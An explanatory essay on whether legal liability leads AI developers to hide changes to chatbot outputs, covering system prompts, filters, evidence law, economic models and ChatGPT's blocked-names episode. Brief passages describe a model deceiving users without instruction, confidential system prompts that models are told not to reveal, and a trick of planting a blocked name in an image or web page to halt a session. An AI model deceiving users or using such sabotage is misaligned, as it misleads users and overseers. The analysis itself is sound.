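# Does legal liability push AI developers to change model outputs covertly?

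## What covert output shaping is, and which laws create liability for outputs

A large language model writes text by predicting which words should come next, based on patterns in an enormous body of existing writing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models to the public as chatbots and to other firms as components for their own software. What a model says depends heavily on which writing its developer trains it on, which answers the developer rewards, what standing instructions the model is given, and what software surrounds it. Output shaping is any deliberate change a developer makes to what a model says, by any of these means.

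The law is one of many reasons developers shape outputs. People have sued over chatbot answers that they say defamed them, reproduced their books or encouraged a relative's suicide. A developer that expects such suits has a clear motive to change the answers. A motive to hide the change is harder to establish, because the accusation combines three claims: that the developer changed the outputs, that it hid the change, and that liability was the reason. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a company may publicly announce a change it made in response to a lawsuit, or hide one it made for unrelated reasons.

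### Where developers can shape an answer

Developers can first shape outputs when they choose the training data. Leaving out pirated novels makes a model less likely to recite them, and legal exposure already matters at this stage. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) trace how each layer of a model's construction affects its outputs, and they give the example of Common Corpus, a collection limited to uncopyrighted or permissively licensed text. Filtering also has unintended effects. The makers of C4, a collection of web text, used a filter to remove harmful content, and it also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text. Users see almost nothing of this stage. In the system card (a long safety report) for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic names "deduplication and classification" among its methods of cleaning the data, but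 its account of the training data doesn't list what they removed.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, often with human raters marking which answers they prefer. It sets the model's manner and much of what it will refuse to say. Developers publish more about this stage. Anthropic has a "constitution" for its Claude models and OpenAI has a "Model Spec", both long statements of how the developer intends its models to behave. Users can read these documents, but models commonly fail to follow them, as Murray-Rust and colleagues point out. Users also can't tell from an answer which part of the training produced it.

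Unlearning is training meant to remove a particular text or particular knowledge from a model. A user who asks for the first page of a novel and gets a vague paraphrase cannot tell whether the model never learned the page, learned it and then lost it, or still retains it but is kept from reproducing it by some other restriction.

A system prompt is a set of instructions in ordinary language that the developer gives the model before the user's message, without changing the trained model. In an example from *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), the system prompt is "Don't generate copyrighted content", the user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach, and the model refuses. The user sees the refusal but usually not the instruction, because most providers keep their system prompts confidential and instruct their models not to reveal them. An overwhelming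 majority of the 109 people who answered the researchers' survey wanted more transparency.

But this secrecy is weak evidence about liability. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) lists the usual justifications for it: protecting proprietary information, making it harder for attackers to extract or override the instructions, and preserving safety limits. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of 407 leaked or reconstructed system prompts from 62 vendors, found mostly operational instructions and comparatively little about values or refusals. A comparison with prompts that vendors had published themselves gave a similar result.

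Some developers publish the prompts that instruct their models. xAI posts the one for its chatbot Grok, so outsiders could see the company add and remove lines about political neutrality and permitted content within a single week of July 2025. But a prompt is only one of the ways a developer shapes outputs. *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) raises the possibility of a form of misleading compliance in which a provider could write a prompt that satisfies regulators and get different behavior through fine-tuning.

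The remaining methods act on individual requests. With prompt rewriting, software alters the user's request before the model receives it. The screen can still show the user's original words above an answer to a slightly different request. Routing sends some requests to a different model from the one the user chose, and without a label, the substitute's answer looks like any other. An output filter checks the model's answer and blocks or cuts it before the user sees it. This is the easiest of these methods to notice because the text stops or never arrives, though the user may not know why. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes blocks that come partway through an answer, after which the customer still pays for the words already delivered.

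### Three levels of disclosure

Covert output shaping is output shaping that the developer does not disclose to users at one or more of three levels. The developer can tell users that a kind of change exists. It can also tell them the rule, meaning which requests trigger the change and what happens to those requests. Finally, it can tell a user, at the time, that the change has affected their answer.

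Claude Fable 5 shows why the levels need separating. In the original system card, quoted at length by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic announced limits on requests for help with building frontier language models, such as the design of specialized chips. Anthropic would weaken its model's answers to these requests rather than send them to another model. It would do this by modifying the prompt, by light fine-tuning, or with steering vectors, which are numbers added to a running model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction. The limits would "not be visible to the user", and Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

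Anyone who read a 319-page document could learn that the change existed and roughly what triggered it, but no user could learn when it had happened. Fortune (2026) reported that critics thought a tool should either do what they asked or tell them it would not. Anthropic backed down the day after the launch. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model. The present arrangement for switching models meets all three levels: Anthropic lists the topics that trigger a switch, shows a notice when one occurs, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

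The company said it set the limits because of the danger of speeding up AI development elsewhere, its own terms against building competing systems, and national security. The company therefore made a change and hid it for a day or so from the people it affected, but its motive was not the threat of a lawsuit over an output.

Suppose a company states on its help page that its chatbot leaves out the names of private individuals when it answers questions about crimes. A user asks who was arrested after a local fire and gets an account with no names and no mention of the policy. The company has disclosed the rule, but not that the rule shaped this answer. The omission is covert, but only mildly, because a user who suspects something can look up the policy.

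When users asked ChatGPT about certain people, the answer stopped and an error message appeared with no reason given. Users knew that the answer had failed, but could not tell whether it had been deliberately blocked or the server had broken. If the message had read "blocked", they would have learned that a restriction existed and had just been applied, but not what the rule was.

A developer might also use the system prompt to tell the chatbot not to discuss a lawsuit over one of the company's products, and not to mention that instruction. If the company has said nothing elsewhere, this is covert at every level. The prompt would be unusually good evidence that the developer hid the change, enough to settle the point, because the instruction to conceal is in writing. It would not fully establish the reason, since many system prompts include a general confidentiality line to make them harder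 to extract.

The definition is awkward to apply to the ordinary case, in which a developer says only that it fine-tuned its model to be "helpful and safe". Users know that a change exists but don't know the rule, so the shaping is technically covert, as it is for nearly every model on the market. That result is tolerable as long as readers don't take "covert" as an accusation. Because fine-tuning affects every answer, a standing statement can replace a notice in the conversation. Whether the statement discloses enough depends on whether the training followed a more specific rule. If the developer trained the model never to mention a particular litigant, "helpful and safe" conceals that rule. If the training had no aim more specific than the description, the developer has little more to disclose.

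### Errors, and models that deceive

Covert output shaping requires a decision by the developer, which separates it from hallucination, a model's unintended false statements. When a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for a real person, it is not carrying out anyone's policy. The distinction is somewhat blurred because developers do choose how readily a model guesses and how readily it admits that it does not know. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ZwillGen, makes this point about the trade-off between answering and being accurate. Setting that balance is output shaping, but any particular false statement that results is still an error.

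A model may also mislead users without any instruction from its developer. Researchers treat this as misalignment, meaning the model fails to behave as its makers intended, and they test for it separately. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behavior, a category in which it included deception by the model. A chatbot that denies having a restriction may be following a secret instruction, or it may have picked up the habit in training meant for another purpose. Only the first case is covert output shaping, but both can produce identical text, so the transcript alone often won't show which one occurred.

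### Changed from what?

A more basic objection is that no unshaped model exists for a developer to depart from. This objection became prominent in July 2026 in response to the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed treating undisclosed steering of a model as deception. ZwillGen argues that a raw model predicts likely words and has no store of verified facts. Any factual reliability it has comes from fine-tuning, system prompts and other controls, the same tools that the agency would call steering. The firm asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford, and it is hard to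 say which of them departed from the correct answer.

EFF (2026), the digital rights group, told the agency much the same in a joint comment, saying that subjective design choices enter at every stage and there is no "unaltered" baseline. Murray-Rust and colleagues reach a similar position from philosophy. Calling an output biased means measuring it against some standard. The designer of a decision-making system can take that standard from the law, but there is usually none for an open-ended conversation.

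This point about neutrality seems correct, and it would be a serious problem for any rule that told developers to restore a model's natural state. A disclosure rule does not require a natural state. To find out whether a developer hid something, one compares what it did, such as adding an instruction, a filter or a training run, with what it told users, if anything, in a help page or notice. *AI Transparency*, a brief for mandatory disclosure from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that government should not dictate where companies set a model's ideological dial, but that the public should know where it is set. ZwillGen criticizes the agency but takes a similar position. It would have regulators ask what a company claims about its system and whether the company can support the claim with evidence. Particular changes can also often be judged against the same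 product as it was shortly before the change.

Part of the objection still holds, because developers make too many choices for any notice to list. Someone has to judge which ones users would want to know about, and people who agree on the definition can still disagree about that.

### The laws that create liability

No general US federal statute makes a developer liable for its model's outputs. Claimants rely on older bodies of law, which differ in who can sue and what the developer must have known or done.

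Defamation law lets people and companies sue over false statements that damage their reputation. The claimant must generally prove that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to somebody else, was at least careless about its truth, and harmed their reputation, though courts presume harm for some grave accusations. Public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The usual remedy is money, since American courts are reluctant to order anyone to stop speaking.

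A copyright owner who sues over a book, song, image or other work must prove ownership and show that the defendant copied protected expression rather than facts or ideas. The owner does not have to prove intent or carelessness. The main defense is fair use, which permits some copying without a license, depending on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. A court can order the defendant to stop copying. It can also award the owner's losses and the infringer's profits or, if the work was registered in time, statutory damages of up to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful.

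Anti-discrimination statutes mainly cover employment, housing and credit. The claimant is either a government agency or a person who lost a job, home or loan. The defendant is typically the employer, landlord or lender that used the system, though claimants have also tried to hold developers liable. To prove disparate treatment, the claimant must show that the defendant treated people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Some statutes also recognize disparate impact claims, which require no proof of intent. Under these statutes, a neutral practice is unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Depending on the statute, courts can award lost pay or other damages and order the defendant to change the practice.

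Negligence is the general law of carelessness. To win compensation, an injured person, or the family of someone who died, must prove that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused the injury or death.

Product liability covers injuries from defective products, and the same people can bring both claims in one suit. They must prove that the product's manufacture, design or warnings were defective and that the defect caused the harm. Strict product liability requires no proof of carelessness, although many states judge designs and warnings by tests close to negligence. Damages compensate the injured and may also punish especially bad conduct. A claimant suing a chatbot's developer may first have to persuade the court that software that produces words is a product.

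## Why a developer facing liability might hide a change

The suspicion that liability leads to covert output shaping rests on four premises:

1. A model's outputs expose its developer to legal claims.
2. Changing the outputs lowers that exposure.
3. Announcing the change would cost the developer more than it would gain.
4. Outsiders are unlikely to discover a hidden change and make the developer pay for it.

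Legal exposure and the chance to reduce it explain why a developer would shape its model's outputs, but not why it would hide the change. A carmaker that replaces a dangerous brake has the same two reasons to act, yet it sends its customers a recall notice. Concealment makes financial sense only if announcing the change is costly and discovery is unlikely. A long list of lawsuits against chatbot makers is therefore good evidence that developers shape outputs, but almost no evidence that they do so secretly.

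### When hiding is the cheaper choice

Take a developer that has already decided to make a change and is choosing whether to tell users. If it tells them, it bears the cost of disclosure, which is what it expects to lose by announcing the change less what it gains by announcing it. If it stays silent, it risks a penalty later. Hiding is cheaper when

d × F < E + V + O − B

The values below are invented, for a single change.

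| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Chance that outsiders discover the hidden change | 20% or 50% |
| F | Penalty if they do | $3 million |
| E | Loss from claimants' use of the announcement as evidence | $0.5 million |
| V | Loss from users who learn of the change and evade it | $0.6 million |
| O | Claims from people whom the change harms | $0.9 million |
| B | Legal and commercial credit for openness | $0.8 million |

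Disclosing the change costs the developer 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.9 − 0.8, or $1.2 million. If the developer hides it and is discovered, the penalty is $3 million. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $0.6 million, so the developer hides the change. With a 50 percent chance, the expected penalty rises to $1.5 million, so it discloses. The two choices cost the same when the chance of discovery is 40 percent.

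F is easy to underestimate because it includes losses that concealment only delays, as well as any punishment for the concealment. If a hidden change is discovered, claimants can still use it as evidence, users can still work around it, and the people it harmed can still sue. The chance of discovery also depends partly on the law. The developers with the most to fear from lawsuits face opponents with unusual power to find hidden changes, because a claimant who sues can demand internal documents.

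A developer's financial incentive to hide a change can differ across the three levels of disclosure. Telling users that a filter exists does little to help them evade it, but publishing the rule may help them a good deal. A person who sees a notice on a particular answer learns that they may have a complaint. A developer could announce that a change exists, keep the rule vague and show no notices, with a financial reason for each choice.

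If B is larger than E, V and O together, the developer gains by disclosing a change even if nobody would otherwise have found out. OpenAI may have been in that position in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued it over his conversations with ChatGPT. Gizmodo reported that the company publicly admitted to cases "where content that should have been blocked wasn't" and said it was changing its models. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's plans to strengthen safeguards in long conversations. OpenAI announced all this while facing a wrongful death suit, when an announcement was most likely to be shown to a jury. But the suit had drawn heavy press coverage, and a developer would earn less credit for announcing a change nobody had asked for.

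### The change as evidence

US federal courts largely bar an injured person's lawyer from arguing that a company admitted fault by changing its chatbot after the injury, so E may be smaller than it first appears. *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*, part of the Federal Rules of Evidence, covers measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely. A claimant may not use such a measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning.

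In the notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407* (2010), the drafting committee gave two reasons for excluding evidence of repairs made after an injury. The first is that a repair is weak evidence of fault, since people also make repairs after pure accidents. The committee quoted an English judge, Baron Bramwell, who denied that people must have been foolish in the past merely because they have since learned better. The second reason, which the committee gave more weight, is that the law should not discourage people from making things safer. The notes mention repairs, safety devices and changes in company rules among the measures that courts had excluded. An output filter resembles a safety device and a rewritten system prompt resembles a change in company rules, so a model update made after an injury seems to be the same kind of measure.

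At least one federal court has applied the rule to software. The case concerned a 2019 crash in which a Tesla equipped with Autopilot software hit a parked car, which then struck two people and killed one of them. In its *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine* of June 2025, the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida held that the plaintiffs could not use later changes to Autopilot to prove Tesla's culpability. The court did admit a December 2023 recall, which Tesla carried out by sending cars a software update, but only to show that a safer design had been feasible.

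Feasibility is one of several exceptions. A claimant may also use a later change to prove who owned or controlled the thing that caused the injury, or to contradict a witness. The exceptions for feasibility, ownership and control apply only if the defendant disputes the point, so a developer can avoid them by conceding it. The exception for contradicting a witness is harder to avoid, because an executive who testifies that the chatbot was as safe as anyone could make it can be asked about the update that made it safer.

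The Florida order also shows that doing nothing carries legal risk. The court allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages using evidence that Tesla knew of a defect and failed to make changes, as long as the earlier accidents that gave it notice were similar enough. This strengthens a developer's motive to change outputs but doesn't directly affect whether to announce the change.

The rule gives limited protection to a service in constant use. According to the committee's notes on a 1997 amendment, it covers only changes that the defendant made after the injury in the lawsuit. Suppose that in March a developer adds a filter against false criminal accusations. A person whom the chatbot defamed in January cannot use the filter to prove fault, but the rule does not stop someone defamed in May, by an answer that the filter missed, from doing so.

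Courts also disagree about whether a change must have been made because of the injury to be kept from the jury. McQuillan (2022), in *Limiting Limited Liability*, compares two cases. In *Chlopek*, a woman lost most of a toe after using a cooling device continuously, and its maker later added a warning against such use. A federal appeals court kept the new label from the jury and called the maker's motive irrelevant. In *In re Davol*, a case about hernia implants, a federal trial court in Ohio required a causal connection between the injury and the later measure, because otherwise almost any later improvement would qualify for exclusion. McQuillan prefers the Ohio approach.

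A routine model update released for several reasons is more likely to be protected under *Chlopek* than under the Ohio approach, which requires the developer to link the update to the injury. That link may be hard to show if the developer has described the update to everyone as a general improvement, so the Ohio approach gives developers a modest reason to be candid about why they made a change.

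State courts follow their own rules. McQuillan notes that at least 42 states have modeled theirs on the federal ones, but the variations matter. Under the Texas Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect*, a claimant cannot use a later repair to prove a defect but can use the manufacturer's written notice of the defect to a purchaser. Announcing a change could therefore create evidence that a silent change would not. It is uncertain whether a line in a chatbot's release notes would count as such notice, especially when the user pays nothing, and a careful lawyer would word the line so that it did not.

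The protection is narrower still in California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the plaintiff blamed a vehicle's plunge into a canyon on its aluminum gearbox. The manufacturer switched to iron three years after the accident. The Supreme Court of California let the jury hear about the switch because the state's rule excluding evidence of later repairs does not apply to strict product liability. The court thought it unrealistic to expect a mass producer to forgo an improvement, and risk countless more lawsuits, just to keep the improvement out of evidence.

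That reasoning is persuasive about whether companies make changes, but less so about whether they announce them. A mechanic can open a gearbox and see that it is iron, but customers have nothing to inspect when a developer rewrites a system prompt.

The law is less settled outside injury cases. Law360's *Remedial Measure Evidence Use In IP Cases Needs Clarity* describes a trademark suit in which General Motors wanted to use the defendant's removal of its designs as proof of intent to copy. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of that evidence without further explanation. A developer that blocks copyrighted text after a complaint therefore can't be sure that a court would exclude evidence of the change, though it might.

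Rule 407 also controls only what a jury hears. A lawyer, reporter or regulator can still read an announcement and look for people it might concern. Even so, E probably matters less to the argument for secrecy than it first appears. If the rule cut E to zero in the example, the cost of disclosure would fall to $0.7 million, and the developer would still hide the change if the chance of discovery were 20 percent.

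### Knowledge and control

An announcement can also be evidence of what the developer knew and when. That knowledge can make a claim easier to win or more expensive to lose. It can establish actual malice in a public figure's defamation suit, and it can make copyright infringement willful, which raises the maximum statutory damages. In personal injury law, knowledge can also be a reason to disclose, because a company that knows of a danger may have a duty to warn about it. A developer that makes the change silently has the same knowledge and usually has internal records of it, so silence only makes the knowledge somewhat harder for a claimant to prove.

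*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court decision, shows how a company's control over content, and its claims about that control, can increase its liability. Prodigy ran online bulletin boards for at least two million subscribers. In October 1994, an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president of criminal fraud, according to MediaLawLetter (1995). An earlier court had compared CompuServe, another online service, to a library or newsstand that could not examine everything it carried. The *Stratton Oakmont* court treated Prodigy differently because it exercised more editorial control, according to the Digital Media Law Project.

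The plaintiffs cited newspaper articles in which Prodigy claimed editorial control and likened itself to a newspaper. They also cited its content guidelines, its software for screening offensive language, and the "Board Leaders" it used to enforce the guidelines. The judge held that Prodigy's "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" had exposed it to greater liability than services that made no such choice.

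A cautious lawyer could conclude from the case that a company should say less about moderation, although Prodigy's guidelines, software and Board Leaders would have been available as evidence even without the press articles. Silence hurt Prodigy's argument that it had stopped reviewing every message by hand long before the accusations appeared. The judge remarked that Prodigy had submitted no documentation of that change or of having publicized it. Recording and announcing the change might have helped its defense.

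Congress reversed the result for message boards in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which says an online service is not the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provides. That protection may not cover a chatbot's developer, because the developer's own model composes the text. The developer also cannot give up control in order to be treated like a library, because its training produces every answer. The case therefore gives the developer little reason to shape outputs less, but some reason to avoid advertising how thoroughly it shapes them.

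Section 230 also addresses what legal scholars call collateral censorship. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, defines it as a private intermediary's suppression of other people's speech to avoid liability for it. A message board operator gains little from any one comment but could lose a great deal in a defamation suit, so it has reason to delete an accurate report of corporate wrongdoing along with malicious rumors, even if the person who wrote the report would have stood by it. Wu attributes the harm to this difference between the intermediary's incentives and the speaker's. Speakers who stay quiet for fear of a lawsuit censor only themselves, and if that is a problem, the remedy is to change the underlying law.

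By this reasoning, a developer with the incentives of an original speaker is not an intermediary. But like the message board, it earns almost nothing from a single answer about a particular mayor or businessman, and a suit over that answer could cost millions, so it may remove true statements along with false ones. The need to sell a useful product limits this, because customers will notice a chatbot that refuses too much.

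Collateral censorship explains why a liable company might remove too much, but not why it would hide the removal. Comparing a chatbot with a platform that hosts comments does suggest why the chatbot's excessive removals could go unnoticed. Someone whose comment is deleted can see that it is gone and complain. When a developer filters a fact out of its model's answers, the user may never know the fact existed, and the people who first reported it are not part of the conversation.

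### What economic models predict

Economists have studied a closely related decision, whether a company tells customers about the risks of its product. In a draft of *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) start by observing that companies publicize good news about risk and suppress bad news, because bad news reduces demand and the price they can charge. How much a company gains by staying silent then depends on the liability rule.

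Suppose a chatbot subscription gives a customer $20 of value a month but also causes an average of $3 in harm. Customers who haven't heard about the risk expect only $1 of harm. If the developer isn't liable, uninformed customers will pay up to $19 and informed ones up to $17, so the developer can earn up to $2 more per customer each month by staying silent. Under strict liability with full compensation, customers expect to recover their losses and will pay up to $20 whether or not they know the risk. The developer pays out $3 on average either way, so it gains nothing by staying silent. A negligence rule restores the motive for silence, because a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing for the harm that remains.

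The published version, *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012), also finds that mandatory and voluntary disclosure rules are equivalent under strict liability, because information about risk is irrelevant to consumers. When companies face negligence liability or none, a company has more reason to investigate its product if it may keep bad results to itself than if it must publish whatever it finds. Mandatory disclosure could therefore leave users better informed about what a developer knows but give the developer less reason to learn about risks.

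This result shows that more liability doesn't always mean more secrecy, but it depends on the victims being customers and receiving full compensation. Many people harmed by a chatbot are not its customers. A man it falsely calls a criminal, for example, may never have used it. Compensation can also fall short, since an author whose book it reproduces recovers nothing if nobody notices the copying. The model also covers announcing a risk rather than a fix. A developer that announces a fix must also consider whether people will evade it and whether the announcement will be used in court, and those concerns can remain under strict liability.

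Customers' ignorance can discourage disclosure. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist selling to some people who know that a product may have bad effects and others who have never considered it. The larger the unaware group, the less likely the monopolist is to disclose, because the announcement would alert them. It discloses more if it can direct the information to people who are already aware. A developer that describes a change in a long technical report, but not in the chat window, would likewise inform mostly people who are already aware, whether or not it intended to.

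Recent work on AI has concentrated on who should pay. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who chooses between a safe course and a risky one and may consult an AI system first. When the system is reliable, it gives the right answer, and otherwise it is no better than a coin toss. A system that is reliable 80 percent of the time is therefore right 90 percent of the time. The expert can pay to check the answer. The developer can spend money to improve reliability, but the expert can't see how much.

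Making the expert liable produces the best decisions about when to rely on the system and when to check it. But it also removes the developer's only reason to spend on accuracy, which is the threat of liability. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that expert liability is preferable only where checking is essential, and that the case for developer liability grows stronger as the technology improves.

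The model supports the claim that liability leads developers to change outputs, even in ways that customers can't see. It provides no evidence that liability makes them hide the changes, because it assumes the developer's investment is invisible and never lets the developer choose whether to reveal it. De Chiara and colleagues relate their work to a 1992 article by Shavell because both consider what courts must know to apply different liability rules. A negligence court has to examine how careful the developer was, but a strict liability court can generally skip that inquiry, so the developer has less to gain from controlling what the court learns.

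Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that B is large. They contend that documentation and transparency reduce the liability of responsible developers, drawing on industries with long experience of dangerous accidents. For nuclear power, they cite research with judges, attorneys and insurers which found that good records of risk management can reduce legal exposure and make insurance easier to get. In aviation, software makers must document their work so that regulators can audit it.

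These examples support keeping good records more than they support telling the public. Airline passengers, for instance, don't get a notice when an engineer changes the flight software. Kierans and colleagues also describe leading AI developers as highly opaque. If openness benefited these companies greatly, they would probably disclose more, unless they have misjudged their own interests. Legislators can raise B directly by offering a safe harbor to companies that disclose.

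### Other reasons to hide a change

A developer may hide a change for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, such as protecting its reputation. The company in Polinsky and Shavell's analysis suppresses bad news even when nobody can sue it, because customers who heard the news would pay less. Developers may also avoid announcing a correction because the announcement would draw attention to the embarrassing answers that prompted it.

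Political pressure can also give a company a reason to hide a change. If its chatbot's answers about an election or a war are in dispute, the company may expect one side to complain if it announces a change and the other to complain if it makes none. Companies can make political changes openly, though, as xAI's published prompts show.

Safety gives developers a respectable reason to withhold detail. Publishing the exact wording that triggers a filter on weapons questions helps people get around the filter, so a developer has reason to withhold it even without a lawsuit. Safety concerns can also lead developers to make changes openly. In a statement reported by Futurism, OpenAI said it had introduced a new default model to detect and respond to signs of distress more accurately. OpenAI was facing the Raine lawsuit at the time, so its description of the change as a safety measure doesn't rule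 out an additional legal motive.

Competition can make a company secretive because rivals might copy its methods, or because the change is aimed at those rivals. Anthropic's invisible limits on Claude Fable 5 were partly aimed at rivals, since the company cited its terms against building competing systems. Competition can also lead to bad outputs. The Raines' lawyer told Time that OpenAI had cut months of testing to a week to beat Google's Gemini. This is an opponent's allegation, and it concerns inadequate safeguards rather than hidden ones.

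Convenience may account for more undisclosed changes than any of these. Dissenting in *Ault*, Justice Clark pointed out that carmakers alter hundreds of details in each year's model, often to cut costs or improve sales, and called it absurd to treat every alteration as an admission of a defect. AI developers also change their models constantly. Writing a notice for each change takes time, and few users would read it. A team may fix a problem and move on without anyone deciding to keep the fix secret, in which case the change is still covert but was not hidden to avoid liability.

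One way to separate these motives is to ask what the developer would have done without the legal risk. In the example, removing E and O, the two costs that come from claimants, lowers the cost of disclosure from $1.2 million to minus $0.2 million. The developer would then announce the change even if it had no fear of discovery, so liability was the reason it hid the change. But if evasion by users would cost $2 million instead of $0.6 million, the cost of disclosure without E and O would still be $1.2 million, and at a 20 percent chance of discovery the developer would hide the change with or without the lawsuits. The test is rough, because B and F also depend partly on the law, but it shows that a developer may have had another reason to hide a change, even one made soon after a lawsuit.

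## Defamation and the blocking of names

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, made one of the earliest threats to sue over a chatbot's answers. In early 2023, members of the public told him that ChatGPT had listed him among the people found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, an arm of the country's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers said he had reported the bribes and had never been charged with a crime, according to Fortune (2023). He gave OpenAI 28 days to act. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the company agreed within that time to filter out the false statements.

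About a month after Hood's threat, a blog reader noticed that ChatGPT failed when his name came up, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*. The problem drew little attention until late November 2024, when users found that "David Mayer" caused the same failure. They soon had a list of six such names.

When ChatGPT reached the name "David Mayer" in an answer, it deleted everything it had written, displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024). 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the error appeared even when a user asked the chatbot to read "reyam divad" from right to left, which suggests that the software was checking the model's answer as well as the user's question. The names caused no problems in OpenAI's API, which other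 companies use to access its models, so the restriction was in the ChatGPT app rather than in the model.

Reporters tried to work out what the six people had in common. The table draws on Ars Technica, Techdirt and The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024). It also includes Mark Walters, an American radio host who had sued OpenAI.

| Name | Likely person | Known complaint about ChatGPT | Blocked? |
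|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue over a false bribery claim | Yes |
| Jonathan Turley | US law professor | Wrote about a false sexual harassment claim, but did not sue | Yes |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert | Wrote about how to have his data deleted | Yes |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None, and he says he never asked for a block | Yes |
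| David Faber | CNBC news anchor | None known | Yes |
| David Mayer | Unclear | None known | Until early December 2024 |
| Mark Walters | US radio host | Sued over a false embezzlement claim | No |

The filter affected anyone who shared a blocked name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list with a student named David Mayer. The filter also let people sabotage the chatbot. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that an image with "David Mayer" in barely legible type could stop a session without the user knowing why. A website owner could also keep ChatGPT from reading a page by putting a blocked name in the text.

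Not everyone the filter was presumably meant to protect welcomed it. Turley told The New York Times that it was chilling for academics to be falsely accused and then "effectively erased", and he complained about the company's lack of response and transparency.

### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI said that ChatGPT may withhold certain information about people to protect their privacy. In a separate statement, it said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer. It declined to comment on individual cases.

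The company confirmed that it had a tool for keeping names out of answers, that one purpose of such restrictions was privacy, and that one block was a mistake. It did not explain why it had blocked the other five names or confirm that defamation was a factor. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who studies the ethics of technology, told The New York Times only that she "could assume" legal trouble had been a consideration.

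Techdirt's writer said that Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, "falsely claims" to know why the names were blocked and, like everyone else, had little more than speculation. Edwards replied in the comments that the filter originated in April 2023, after the settlement with Hood, and was meant to stop ChatGPT inventing things about people. He added that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed them.

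Edwards makes a good case that legal pressure led OpenAI to block Hood's name. The mayor threatened to sue, OpenAI agreed to filter the statements, and the name stopped working soon afterward. Techdirt's skepticism is better founded for the other names. The Ars Technica article is more cautious than its headline, describing those names as "likely" filtered because of complaints. OpenAI has not disputed this explanation, but that means little because the company refuses to discuss individual cases. Lawsuits also don't explain the list, which omitted Walters, who had sued, and included Zittrain, who had not.

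OpenAI clearly changed ChatGPT's outputs, and in Hood's case a legal threat was very probably the reason. It also partly hid the change. OpenAI's policy let anyone ask it to remove or limit access to their data, so users could have learned that some restrictions on personal information existed. But OpenAI didn't tell them which names were affected, and the message they saw looked like a malfunction. Zittrain, who co-founded Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared it to the "blue screen of death" that appears when Windows crashes (Berkman Klein Center, 2024).

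There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the uninformative message because of liability. A programmer may have reused a standard error. The company may also have wanted to protect the people named, since a message such as "this person has asked us not to discuss them" could make users wonder what that person is hiding. Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, notes the related worry that trying to remove a name can draw attention to it, which is roughly what happened.

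### Why blocking a name is cheaper than correcting a model

A language model stores information as patterns spread across its internal numbers, so OpenAI could not edit an entry in ChatGPT to change Hood from "guilty" to "whistleblower". A developer can train the model further on accurate accounts of the bribery case, but must then test whether the falsehood returns when users phrase the question differently and whether the training has damaged other answers. The developer may have to repeat the tests for the next model.

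To filter a name, the developer adds it to a list that the app checks before showing an answer. The Wall Street Journal compares this to a rule from an earlier era of computing, in which a program deletes the text and prints an error if the name appears. The developer can use the same list with each new model.

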